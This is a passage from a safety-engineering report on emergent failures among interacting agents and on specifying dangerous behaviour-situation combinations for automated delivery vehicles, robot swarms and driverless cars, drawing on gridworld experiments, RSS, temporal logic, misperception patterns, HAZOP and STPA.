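They used two types of agent. The planning agents have access to the map and the targets, and treat the task as a travelling salesperson problem, finding the shortest tour through a set of points. They build the tour greedily, without accounting for other agents. The learning agents are neural networks trained with advantage actor-critic, which learns a policy together with an estimate of expected reward. Each learning agent observes only its own two coordinates and those of the nearest target. The team trained the learning agents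 separately and then put them together, as might happen with machines from different vendors.

In the first world, five coins lie along a quarter circle. The left agent is equally far from the upper left coin and the lower right coin, so its choice between them is essentially random. If it heads for the lower right coin, the other agent, which starts four steps closer, gets there first. The same happens at the next two coins, so the left agent trails behind and never collects anything. The pair then needs 20 steps, the length of the other agent's route.

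For the planning agents, the team changed the reward for a step from −1 to −0.55 − 0.05y, where y is the agent's vertical coordinate. The penalty for a step then varies slightly by row, which breaks the tie and sends the left agent to the upper coin. For the learning agents, the team changed how an agent picks its nearest target. If the other agent is in the way, the distance to that agent is added to the path length. This adds four steps to the path length for the lower right coin, so the left agent goes up instead, collects the two top coins and leaves three for its partner.

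The team then made 20 random arrangements of between 2 and 12 coins along the quarter circle. Both types of agent showed the unwanted behaviour in 15 of these arrangements. The changes reduced the average number of steps by at least four for both types. The team left out one of the ten training runs for the learning agents because it failed to converge.

This case does not fit the definition neatly. The agents did collect all the coins, and "as few steps as possible" is a matter of degree, whereas F∗ has to be true or false. Read strictly, that phrase rules out every route longer than the shortest one, so in practice somebody has to set a limit on the number of steps.

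### Blocking a doorway

The second world is more like the narrow street. Two rooms share a doorway, and each agent has to reach a target in the other room. Both start equally far from the doorway, arrive at the same moment and block each other. Neither reaches its target, and the simulation stops after 30 steps.

The planning agents needed a more complicated change here. Their reward for a step became (5/y)·∛(x/4 − 1) − 1, where x is the horizontal coordinate. This reward is −1 in column 4, lower in columns with smaller x and higher in columns with larger x. The highest-reward paths to the doorway then differ in length, and the agents reached both targets in 16.8 steps on average, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16.1 to 17.5. For the learning agents, the team added an extra target in a corner, which one agent must visit first when both are equally far from their targets. This adds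 two steps to the left agent's route, and the pair finished in 13 steps on average. That average covers only the six of ten training runs that converged.

All four changes worked, but the team designed them after seeing what went wrong. The reward formulas suit particular layouts, and the changes for the learning agents rely on information about the other agent that the original specification left out. Altmann and colleagues also note that the chase in the coin world could start again if two paths to the same coin cross only just before it, because the extra distance then takes effect too late. The experiments show that changing the local specifications can repair a known failure, but they provide less evidence about how to find an unknown one.

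### Where the fault lies

Altmann and colleagues map their account onto the chain of fault, error and failure from functional safety. The fault is the mismatch between the local specifications and the intended one, which they link to ISO 21448's insufficiency of specification. The error is the resulting deviation from the intended global behaviour, and the failure is the eventual visible effect, such as the deadlock.

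Both agents are working correctly at the doorway, so neither contains a fault in the sense of ISO 26262. The fault lies in how the designers divided the task, because they gave each agent a goal and a penalty per step but did not account for the other agent. Improving either agent would not help, since a better planner would reach the doorway at the same time. An agent that wasted two steps would have got through, and the extra target in the corner makes the left agent do this.

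The mapping also shows who has to make the repair. If one company designed both agents, its engineers can revise the division of the task. The University of York's *Controlling interactions between components*, part of a guide to assuring autonomous systems, similarly notes that mitigating unsafe interactions may require additional safety requirements. In the narrow street, two separate makers each wrote a reasonable specification for their own vehicle, and nobody divided a joint task between the two, so no one is clearly responsible for the fault.

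### Ignorance as the cause

In his talk *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby, a formal verification specialist, suspects that the word "emergence" is "more glitter than substance" here. Traffic jams look emergent until the model includes the rule that fast cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake slow ones and have to brake. On this view, a failure counts as emergent only while people lack a model that predicts it. The gridworlds support this view, since anyone who drew both agents' paths would foresee the collision at the doorway.

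Rushby asks how a system can fail even though engineers have verified both its components and its design. One possibility is that they verified the properties P, Q and R, but nobody had thought of a property S that also mattered. S is easy to miss because stating it may require terms that do not apply to any component. For example, "collision" does not describe anything that a brake or a steering motor does.

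The other possibility is an interaction that nobody anticipated. Suppose engineers prove that components A and B together deliver one property, and that A and C together deliver another. When all three run, the first property can still fail because C affects how A and B work together. In a delivery vehicle, A might be the path planner, B the brakes and C the radio. If the radio loses its signal and keeps resending, it may use so much processor time that braking requests arrive late. Rushby cites this kind of problem to explain why the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

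Rushby traces both possibilities to ignorance, which can concern the requirements, the behaviours of each component or the interactions between them. Designers can rule out some interactions, for instance by giving each program its own share of memory and processor time. Components can still affect each other through the physical machine, as the tyres and fuel tanks did in Rushby's example of Concorde.

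Vehicles from different makers can affect one another through their movements on the street, even though they share no processor. Kopetz and colleagues point out that drivers coordinate largely by watching how other cars move, and that designers may be unaware of such indirect channels. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* therefore asks analysts to consider behaviour that is harmless in itself but provokes a dangerous reaction in another system or a person. The swerve around a lamp post's shadow would be an example if an oncoming cyclist swerved in response.

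Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, derived safety goals for the subsystems of a partly automated vehicle from the goals for the whole vehicle, and monitored both levels while it ran. The subsystem monitors caught some violations of the vehicle's goals but missed others, so meeting the subsystem goals did not guarantee meeting the vehicle's goals. Monitoring both levels also exposed safety-related errors that human testers might not have noticed.

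Rushby objects that this approach joins local goals with "and", then adds an unknown remainder, which he considers a poor picture of how components interact. The objection also applies to F̂, because F̂ is a conjunction of specifications, each tested on one agent. A better local specification would include assumptions about the other agents, for example "deliver the parcel, provided that no other vehicle reaches the gap at the same time". Engineers can then check whether the assumption is likely to hold. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems?*, describes how software that exhaustively explores a very abstract design can help people find such assumptions.

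### Requirements for a swarm

Robot swarms are a useful test because their designers program individual robots and rely on interactions between them to produce the group's behaviour. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes an assurance process with six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements, managing data, designing the behaviour, verifying it and deploying it. The paper found that existing robot standards cover single robots and not the swarm. Its example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. One hazard is that robots block critical paths.

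Several of their example requirements apply only to the swarm as a whole:

| Requirement | Can one robot's record show a violation? |
|---|---|
| Robots within 3 m of a guest move at less than 0.25 m/s | Yes |
| Fewer than 10% of robots stand still outside the delivery site at any time | No |
| Robots come within 2 m of a person fewer than 10 times in total per 1,000 seconds | Only if that robot alone reaches the limit |
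| A guest receives information from fewer than five robots at a time | No |
| If communication fails in 10% of the swarm, high-impact collisions rise by less than 0.1% | No |

The requirements on standing still and on encounters define unwanted collective behaviour without prescribing what any one robot should do. A robot counts as standing still after ten seconds without moving, which makes the limit easy to measure. The numbers are harder to justify because the team based them on the hazards, the available measurements and what was realistic for these robots, so they partly reflect what the robots can do rather than what guests need. An expert in safety-critical systems reviewed the requirements, and the team checked almost all of them in simulation.

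In a follow-up, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected several kinds of evidence on whether a robot swarm would keep a fire exit clear. Five robots wandered at random around a square arena 3.7 m wide, avoiding obstacles and searching for three coat carriers. Robots had to stay out of a red zone at the exit, and no more than one was allowed to enter an amber zone around it. The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a detailed one and 5 with real robots, each covering about 200 seconds. They also used model checking, which explores every possible run of a mathematical model.

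All the methods found that the swarm violated the requirement. The averages per trial show how much the detailed simulator underestimated the problem:

| Condition | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because the team built the mathematical model from the simulators' data. The physical trials are the most independent check, but there were only five, and the tracking cameras lost sight of one robot for up to 22.8 seconds. The red-zone violation is also a doubtful example of emergence, because nothing in a robot's program keeps it away from the fire exit, and a single robot wandering at random would eventually reach it too. Crowding in the amber zone is a better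 example, because it takes at least two robots. The proposed remedy for the fire exit is a local one, a radio beacon that the robots are programmed to avoid.

In the simple simulator, robots also spent more time avoiding obstacles and one another than working. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that this could lead to livelock, in which robots keep moving without getting any work done. A rule against standing still would not catch this, so a swarm also needs a requirement that it make progress.

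Collective failures can also start with an attack. Kaloudi and Li's *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems* considers a drone swarm in which an attacker feeds false data to the sensors. The drones misjudge their state and issue wrong commands, and their interactions can amplify the error. The paper compares four methods of risk analysis on seven factors, including feedback, timing and uncertainty. A security-oriented version of STPA dealt best with interactions and feedback but could not express uncertainty. Probabilistic methods could express uncertainty but handled interactions poorly. No method covered all seven factors well. The comparison rests on published literature and a hypothetical scenario, so it can help in choosing a method but does not measure how many failures each would find.

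### When nobody has the global specification

The formal account assumes that the designers know F∗ exactly. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in practice, and on a public street it rarely does. Without F∗, nobody can evaluate the second half of the definition, so engineers need a substitute for F∗.

The most practical substitute is probably a list of states that the group must never reach. The rule "No street stays blocked in both directions for more than two minutes" is enough to classify the deadlock as unwanted without specifying how vehicles should share a street. A forbidden state is also enough for a formal result. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two AI agents can reach a forbidden goal by combining their capabilities even when neither can reach it alone. A list of forbidden states resembles Leveson's hazards, applied to the traffic instead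 of to one vehicle. Like any list, it is limited because it cannot include Rushby's property S.

Kopetz and colleagues offer some help with finding S. They call a phenomenon emergent if explaining it requires concepts that do not apply to the parts in isolation, whether or not it surprises anybody. This definition needs no global specification. An analyst can ask which words describe a group of delivery vehicles but not a single one, and arrive at "queue", "convoy", "blockage" and "crowding". Each word suggests a requirement that a maker looking at one vehicle might have missed. However, the definition does not distinguish wanted from unwanted behaviour. Kopetz and colleagues also count as emergent a group of computers' ability to keep correct time when one of their clocks is faulty, which is what the designers want.

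Engineers can also compare the group with its members working alone. At the doorway, each agent reaches its target when alone, but neither does when both are present, so something has gone wrong whatever F∗ is. In the coin world, two agents take the same 20 steps that one would take, so the second contributes nothing. This comparison takes little effort and requires no agreement on values, but it detects only lost performance. It would miss, for example, twenty delivery vehicles that all deliver on time but crowd pedestrians off a pavement.

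Both the list and the comparison require running the components together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running groups of AI agents together over many rounds of interaction, because such failures take time to develop. A maker of delivery vehicles can run twenty copies of its own vehicle together, but it cannot test every mixture of vehicles from different makers, with different software versions, that might meet in a narrow street.

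## Specifying combinations of behaviour and situation that can cause harm

A maker that cannot test every encounter in a narrow street can still describe what would make an encounter dangerous. The description has to pair a behaviour with a situation, because a swerve that is harmless on an empty street can injure a cyclist. A critical combination is a behaviour and a situation that together can lead to harm, though either alone may be harmless. ISO 26262's hazardous event is one version of this concept. An entry such as "brakes too late in town traffic" includes both the behaviour and the situation, but a tester can't tell from it when braking counts as too late.

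### The form of an entry

A person or a program can check an entry that states a condition on the situation, a condition on the behaviour, a time window and the harm. Suppose a delivery vehicle approaches a pedestrian who is standing in its lane, and the behaviour in question is holding speed v. The vehicle travels v·t before its brakes act, where t is the reaction time of sensors, software and brakes together. Braking at a rate a then takes a further v²/(2a). Holding speed is therefore critical when

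v·t + v²/(2a) > gap ahead.

A faster model of the delivery vehicle, for example, drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h), reacts in 0.5 s and is 20 m from the pedestrian. On a dry road it can brake at 5 m/s² and needs 15 m to stop, 5 m while reacting and 10 m while braking. On a wet road it can brake at only 2.5 m/s² and needs 25 m, 5 m while reacting and 20 m while braking. The same behaviour is therefore safe on the dry road but critical on the wet one, where the vehicle would hit the pedestrian at about 5 m/s even if it began to react at once. The original model, at its top speed of 25 km/h, would need about 8 m on the dry road and 13 m on the wet one, so it could stop in time on either.

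The time window matters even on the dry road, where the vehicle uses up its 5 m margin in half a second.

| Part | Entry for the dry road |
|---|---|
| Situation | A person stands in the lane 20 m ahead, and the road allows braking at 5 m/s² |
| Behaviour | The vehicle holds 10 m/s |
| Time window | For more than 0.5 s |
| Harm | It hits the person, at about 7 m/s if it holds speed for a full second |

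The same behaviour can cause different harm in different situations. Stolte and colleagues' hazard table for their road-works vehicle lists failing to stop for a stranded car twice. If a person is standing between the two vehicles, the team expects a collision to cause severe injuries, but also expects the person to step aside easily. People sitting in the stranded car can hardly escape, but the team expects no injuries because the bodywork protects them.

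Entries can also use ordinary words in a fixed pattern. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (Dobi, Gleirscher and colleagues, 2015) rewrote an industrial partner's hazard list for a lorry's drive train with the keywords WHILE, IF, THEN and ELSE. "Unintended start" became, in effect: IF the lorry is standing and nobody has requested torque, THEN the drive axle receives torque. Negating the last clause turns the hazard into a requirement that engineers can test or prove. The entry for "unintended stopping" includes a time window, because the lorry has to come to a standstill after N time steps. The rewriting also showed that "unintended start below 5 km/h" was a duplicate, because it is a special case of "unintended start".

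### Distance and time rules

The simplest rules use only positions and speeds. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, which is the time left before impact if nobody changes speed. For the pedestrian at 20 m, it is 2 s on either road. The delivery vehicle needs at least 1.5 s on the dry road and 2.5 s on the wet one, so a single threshold would be too strict on the dry road or too lax on the wet one. Time to collision also misses the danger when two vehicles travel close together at the same speed, because the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite. A vehicle one metre behind a van still has almost no chance of avoiding a collision if the van brakes.

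Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, covers this case with a minimum following distance. The rule assumes that the front vehicle brakes as hard as it can, while the rear vehicle accelerates throughout its reaction time and only then brakes, at a rate it can guarantee:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

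Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the rear vehicle's reaction time and a_acc is its greatest acceleration. b_min is the rear vehicle's guaranteed braking, and b_max is the hardest braking expected from the front vehicle. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. With both vehicles at 10 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a_acc = 1 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 9.9 m. The critical combination is a gap shorter than the minimum distance and a rear vehicle that does not brake at b_min after its reaction time. RSS also has rules for sideways distance, right of way and limited visibility.

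*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes RSS and similar frameworks as contracts. The rules define safe behaviour for one vehicle on the assumption that everyone else behaves reasonably.

### Temporal logic

A distance rule applies to one instant. Signal Temporal Logic can express conditions that extend over time, because it adds operators such as "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic and applies them to measured quantities. Let d be the gap, s the stopping distance from the formula above and b the current braking in m/s². A requirement for the dry road might be:

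G( d ≤ s + 2 → F[0, 0.5] (b ≥ 5) )

In words: at every moment of the trip, if the gap is at most 2 m longer than the stopping distance, the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² or harder at some moment in the next half second. The negation is the critical combination:

F( d ≤ s + 2 ∧ G[0, 0.5] (b < 5) )

At some moment the gap is that short, and throughout the next half second the vehicle brakes more gently than it should. The harm needs its own formula, such as F[0, T] (d ≤ 0), which means the gap reaches zero by the time the scenario ends at T. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use this crash check but write it in first-order logic for simplicity.

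Writing out the translation helps to reveal mistakes. A vehicle that taps its brakes briefly every half second satisfies the requirement and still hits the pedestrian. Replacing "b ≥ 5" with "b ≥ 5 U v = 0" makes the vehicle keep braking until it stands still, but then it has to stop completely even if the pedestrian has left the road after one second. A better version ends the braking when the vehicle stands still or the gap is long enough again:

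G( d ≤ s + 2 → F[0, 0.5] ( b ≥ 5 U (v = 0 ∨ d > s + 2) ) )

A program can check a recorded drive or a simulation against this formula and report by how many metres the vehicle missed the requirement. The check is reliable only if the program receives accurate values of d, s and b.

### Patterns of missed detections

If the vehicle's neural network does not detect the pedestrian, the vehicle has no value for the gap. Missing the pedestrian in one camera frame is usually harmless, because the network detects the pedestrian in the next frame and the vehicle brakes slightly harder, but a long series of misses can be fatal. A useful entry therefore has to specify the number of errors, the period in which they occur and the situation.

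Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, built a safety case for perception on such entries. The half that describes the situation is a *hazardous-behaviour-sensitive scenario*. This is a set of drives in which the traffic and other people's reactions are such that some behaviour by the vehicle would end in a crash. The other half is a *misperception pattern*, a condition on the errors, for example that the network misses a vehicle within 20 m in at least 30% of frames. A drive d satisfies the pair if

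HBSS(d) ∧ ∃ d′ ⊆ d: MP(d′),

which means that the whole drive fits the scenario and some stretch d′ of it contains the errors. In one of their examples, a vehicle is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming car that is too close to stop. The misperception pattern consists of all the sequences of frames in which the software misses or misplaces the oncoming car for long enough to start the turn.

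In Salay and colleagues' second example, a vehicle travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car and should brake comfortably to a halt 4 m behind it. Using physics and simulation, they found that the shortest interruption in braking that causes a crash is 0.48 s, or five frames at ten frames per second. This interruption starts 19.65 m from the stopped car, and the vehicle accelerates during it. The tracker, which retains objects between frames, drops a car only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector has to miss the car in at least 14 frames. Fourteen misses do not always cause a crash, because the tracker can bridge several short series of misses, but they cautiously count every drive with at least 14 misses as a crash.

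The pattern can then be linked to a crash rate. The team tested a detector on recordings from Karlsruhe:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Car ahead missed | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with a 99% margin for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.001% | 0.2% |

Weighting each kind of scene by how common it is gives an upper bound of about one crash in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume one approach every 500 m, so the bound is about one crash in 5,000 km. Crowded scenes contribute almost nine-tenths of it. The detector did slightly better in these scenes, but their contribution is large because 67 frames leave a wide margin for error. More test data could therefore lower the bound considerably without any change to the detector.

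The calculation's weakest point is its assumption that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector which misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every later frame. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 looks so odd that the detector always misses it. The vehicle would then crash about once in 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated bound. The pattern of 14 misses would still be correct, but its calculated probability would be far too low.

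### From missed braking back to missed detections

Czarnecki and Kuwajima turned this approach into a general method, MoSAFE, which works backwards from dangerous behaviour through the software. A *hazardous behaviour pattern* specifies how far, and for how long, the vehicle must depart from its intended behaviour to cause harm. A *hazardous error pattern* does the same for the output of one component.

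Their main example is a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s. It should brake at a gentle 1 m/s² and stop 5 m short, and it can brake at up to 8 m/s² if necessary. They first check that the intended behaviour is safe, since no analysis of errors would help if it were not. They then interrupt the braking in a mathematical model. Two interruptions totalling 4 s lead to a crash at 6 m/s. A single interruption of 2.39 s, at the worst possible moment, has the same result. In this model one interruption can always replace several and do more damage, so the total duration is enough to limit the harm:

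| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Highest possible severity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No crash | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| 3.57 to 7.83 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

The severity classes apply to people wearing seat belts in the front of the car, so they could not be reused for a pedestrian. The timing of an error matters more here than its size. If the car always brakes at half the required rate, it corrects itself as it gets closer and overshoots by less than 2 m, well within the 5 m margin.

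The approach takes up to 15 s, or 150 steps of 0.1 s, and a crash requires at least 19 steps without braking. Czarnecki and Kuwajima find the errors that could cause this by looking for the *weakest precondition*, the broadest condition on a component's input that produces a given output. The planner stops braking whenever the tracker loses the stationary vehicle, so a crash requires the track to be lost in at least 19 steps. The tracker can compensate for some of the detector's misses but never adds any, so a crash also requires the detector to miss the vehicle in at least 19 frames.

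The derivation stops at the detector, because nobody can list the images that a neural network will misread. Instead, engineers measure how often the detector produces the pattern in each kind of scene. Engineers cannot work backwards from module to module in driving software that consists mainly of neural networks, because its modules exchange numbers that people cannot interpret or write conditions on. They can still work out the hazardous behaviour patterns, because these describe only what the vehicle does.

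Czarnecki and Kuwajima compared the method with a real driving system running in a detailed simulator. Once adjusted to that system, the model predicted that up to 16 missed frames would be safe. They tested five different numbers of consecutive misses, running 100 simulations for each. The car never collided with 23 misses, collided in 17% of runs with 24, and collided in every run with 27. The model was stricter mainly because it assumes that the car accelerates as hard as it can whenever it fails to detect the obstacle.

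This supports the model for one braking scenario. However, Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example safety case then uses the simulator figure of 24 misses in 56 frames as its limit, instead of the stricter limit derived from the model. No collisions in 100 runs is still compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%.

### Choosing the level of detail

Adding detail makes an entry more accurate, but the number of combinations grows quickly. *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (Gleirscher, 2017) combines ten causes of danger, including sensor faults, low fuel and an inattentive driver, which produces 7,128 possible states and 51,984 transitions. Keeping only the transitions that lead directly into a dangerous state reduces this to 112 states and 372 transitions, which a team could conceivably review.

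Gleirscher also links causes to particular situations. Poor human driving can cause a near-collision when a person is steering but not when the car is driving itself, so the analyst can omit that cause when analysing self-driving.

Too little detail can also cause problems, because components may receive higher safety ratings than they need. Stolte and colleagues began with a single safety goal, that the road-works vehicle must not cross the marking of the hard shoulder. This goal led to high ratings for the sensors, the control software and the actuators. They then separated steering beyond the specified angle from steering within it. Preventing the larger angles kept the highest level, ASIL D, but the original goal dropped to ASIL B, because a vehicle that drifts out slowly gives other drivers time to react. The distinction was useful because a simple limit on the steering could enforce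 it.

### Conditions the vehicle cannot observe

The stopping-distance rule depends on a, which varies with how slippery the road is, and the delivery vehicle's camera doesn't measure that. Czarnecki and Kuwajima separate conditions that affect whether a behaviour causes harm from conditions that affect what the sensors receive. In their example, road friction affects only the harm, an obstacle's colour affects only the camera image, and the obstacle's presence affects both. An analyst can use friction in a simulation, where its value is known, but a vehicle on the street needs an estimate or a cautious default.

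An observable quantity can also be the wrong one for describing a malfunction. Dobi and colleagues described unintended acceleration in terms of unrequested engine torque, after rejecting "vehicle speed increases". A lorry going downhill speeds up without any fault, while one going uphill may slow down even though its engine is delivering torque that nobody requested.

ISO 21448 calls for engineers to identify triggering conditions, but with neural networks they may be unable to name them. A detector can miss an object because of the background of an image or noise that nobody can describe. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that safety does not require this knowledge, as long as engineers measure the error rate in each kind of scene. This is reasonable for estimating an average, but it is less helpful for repairing the detector. The average for "daylight, dry road" can also hide the fact that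 the detector always misses a particular unusual car.

### Assumptions about other people

Many entries contain a guess about how somebody else will react. When Stolte and colleagues rated the hazard of their vehicle braking unexpectedly on the way to a job, they assumed that the driver behind was 35 m away, reacted after 1.5 s and braked at 6 m/s². If both vehicles are travelling at 90 km/h and the one in front slows at 4 m/s², the rate in one of their entries, the driver behind stays more than 20 m away. If the reaction takes 2.5 s instead, perhaps because the driver is looking at a phone, the vehicles collide.

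The most delicate assumption in RSS is how hard the vehicle in front can brake. In the earlier example, the rule required a gap of 9.9 m because the van might brake at 8 m/s². If the van could brake at only 5 m/s², 6.2 m would be enough. If it hit a wall and stopped instantly, the delivery vehicle would need 16.2 m. An entry should therefore state such assumptions as part of the situation, so that an investigator can tell whether the vehicle broke the rule or another road user did something outside the rule's assumptions.

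### Thresholds that are too cautious

Assuming the worst in response to all this uncertainty could make the delivery vehicle impractical. If it always kept 16.2 m behind a van, other drivers would probably pull into the gap, and it would have to brake again each time. On a street lined with parked cars, somebody could step out at almost any point. To stop within 5 m on a dry road, the vehicle could drive at no more than 18 km/h. If it had to allow for a wet road and a person stepping out only 2 m ahead, its limit would be about 8 km/h, which might be too slow for customers to find the service useful.

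Excessive caution can also cause harm. Czarnecki and Kuwajima list unintended hard braking as a hazardous behaviour because another vehicle may run into the back of the car. Any threshold that triggers braking therefore needs a second entry describing when braking is critical, for example when a cyclist is following closely and the object ahead is a plastic bag. With both entries, engineers can see how moving the threshold reduces one danger and increases the other.

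Czarnecki and Kuwajima split the probability of a dangerous combination into two factors:

P(behaviour and situation) = P(behaviour | situation) · P(situation)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company accepts a dangerous combination of behaviour and situation on one trip in a million. If the situation occurs on one trip in a hundred, the vehicle may show the behaviour in at most one in 10,000 of those situations. If it occurs on every trip, the limit is one in a million. The company can therefore accept a higher rate of the behaviour in rare situations and concentrate its effort on common ones, provided it has correctly estimated how often each situation occurs.

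## Finding and listing the critical combinations

ISO 26262 suggests a direct way to find critical combinations. Analysts list what can go wrong inside the vehicle and the situations it can meet, then pair every item on one list with every item on the other. Bagschik and colleagues did this for the unmanned vehicle that follows road-works crews along German hard shoulders. The method produced more than 21,000 pairs, even though few driverless vehicles have a simpler task.

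Bagschik and colleagues looked for malfunctions by adapting HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Analysis), which the chemical industry developed in the early 1970s. A HAZOP team takes one part of a plant, one of its parameters and a guideword, such as a valve, "flow" and "too much", and asks whether the combination could cause trouble. Bagschik and colleagues replaced the plant parts with skills of the vehicle, such as perceiving objects or planning a path. For example, the skill "plan trajectory", the parameter "turn rate" and the guideword "physically not possible" describe a vehicle that plans a bend it cannot drive. They identified 37 malfunctions across 16 functions this way.

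The situations were coarse, with features such as the weather classed only as valid or invalid. This gave 5,328 pairs of malfunction and scene for each of the vehicle's four operating modes, or 21,312 in total. A database then filtered out nonsensical pairs, such as overlooking an object on an empty hard shoulder, or driving at 80 km/h in a mode that allows only 10 km/h. Of the 1,462 pairs that remained, experts judged 750 hazardous.

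The database also removed some pairs that made sense. Following ISO 26262, it kept only cases with a single failure, and it counted driving outside the vehicle's limits as a failure. It therefore excluded the case of a vehicle that overlooks a person while driving in unsuitable weather. Bagschik and colleagues note that allowing two failures at once would significantly increase the number of cases.

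### Starting from visible behaviour

Many of the cases were duplicates, because different malfunctions led to the same hazard with the same rating. Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*, avoid such duplicates by ignoring malfunctions at first. A car that drifts into the oncoming lane may have misread the lane markings, misjudged its own position, planned a bad path or broken a steering part. Graubohm and colleagues list nine possible causes for this movement. The oncoming driver faces the same danger whatever the cause, so one entry is enough.

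The analysis starts from six ways a vehicle's movement can go wrong. The vehicle can fail to accelerate, brake or change course when it should, or it can do one of these improperly.

The argument for this uses sets. Let M be the set of malfunctions, D the set of deviations and S the set of scenes, and let g be the function that assigns to each malfunction the deviation it causes. Several malfunctions cause the same deviation, so D is smaller than M, and there are fewer pairs to examine:

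|D × S| < |M × S|

The analyst loses no hazards as long as D contains the effect of every malfunction, written g(M) ⊆ D. Each of the road-works vehicle's 37 malfunctions fits one of the six deviations. There are 37 × 144 = 5,328 pairs per mode, or 21,312 across the four modes. Starting from deviations would have reduced the total to 6 × 144 × 4 = 3,456 before any filtering.

The function g is a simplification, because a vehicle that misjudges its own speed might brake too late in one scene and drift sideways in another. The argument still holds if D contains both deviations, since the analyst pairs every deviation with every scene.

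D can also contain deviations that no single malfunction causes. When two delivery vehicles wait for each other in a narrow street, neither accelerates when it should, although nothing in either vehicle has failed. An analyst working from a list of malfunctions would have no reason to include this case. For systems without a complete specification, covering such cases is probably a bigger advantage than the saving in effort.

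Graubohm and colleagues tried the method in a project to build four driverless cars for city streets. In their example scenario, a pedestrian appears from behind an obstruction, walks across the neighbouring lane and stops at the centre line. The car should slow down, move to the far side of its own lane and pass at low speed. They considered five deviations from this behaviour and found five hazardous scenarios. In three, the car endangers the pedestrian by not slowing down, accelerating, or steering towards the pedestrian. In the other two, it endangers its passengers by braking suddenly or hitting something at the roadside. One of the five deviations, failing to move to the far side of the lane, does not appear among the hazardous scenarios. The list of deviations is systematic, but experts still decide which are dangerous.

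The method requires a description of the desired behaviour in each scenario, and designers of an open-world system often lack one. Graubohm and colleagues recommend starting with a few important scenarios and adding more later in development. The method also does not link a hazard to the component responsible, so engineers have to trace the causes afterwards.

The six deviations cover only movement. A delivery vehicle also uses indicators and exchanges radio messages, and another driver may pull out because of a wrong signal. Adding "gives no signal when it should" and "gives a wrong signal" makes eight deviations.

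### Guidewords for perception

Guidewords can help to trace a deviation back to its cause, although the usual ones do not suit cameras and neural networks very well. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, revised the classical HAZOP list for machine perception. They dropped "before" and "after", because they were interested in what the system believes is around it and not in the order in which it noticed things. They also added "intermittent". They illustrate many of the guidewords with real errors:

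| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | Misses something relevant | A pedestrian partly hidden by trees |
| More | Finds more things than are relevant | Joints in the concrete taken for taxiway lines |
| As well as | Finds something that is not there | A cloud formation taken for a crossing lorry |
| Other than | Puts something in the wrong class | The moon taken for an amber traffic light |
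| Late | Recognises something too late to act safely | A pedestrian recognised 1.2 s before impact |
| Intermittent | Finds and loses something, or keeps changing its class | The same pedestrian, reclassified several times |

The last two examples come from the accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The software repeatedly reclassified her, which was dangerous because another part of the software discarded the record of her movement each time. As a result, the software could not work out that she was crossing the road. Molloy and McDermid conclude that analysts need to know the design of the system and its surroundings to judge whether a deviation matters.

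For each combination of parameter and guideword, the analyst records the deviation, the hazard, the situation, the consequences, possible causes and any resulting safety requirement. In an analysis of a lane-centring function, one parameter is the area the car considers drivable. Under the guideword "as well as", the car mistakes another surface for part of the road. It might drive onto the hard shoulder on a motorway, or into a cycle lane or onto the pavement in a town. Another parameter is the predicted curvature of the lane. Under the guideword "more", the car overestimates the curvature and slows down too much before a bend. Another vehicle may then cut into the gap on a motorway, or drivers behind may overtake out of frustration on a smaller road.

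A guideword can be useful even if the result is absurd. Applying "reverse" to the distance to the car in front gives a negative distance, which is impossible, so the software should reject such values. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that contributed to two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

The number of combinations grows quickly, so Molloy and McDermid advise choosing a suitable level of detail and noting when a guideword only repeats an earlier result. Guidewords also apply only to parameters someone has listed. If the designers of the delivery vehicle list only "pedestrians", "vehicles" and "lane markings", they will not find combinations involving a fire hose by applying guidewords.

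### Working backwards with STPA

STPA starts from the losses people want to avoid and works back to their causes. It has four steps:

1. Stakeholders list the losses, and analysts list the hazards that can lead to them, using Leveson's definition of a hazard. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains.
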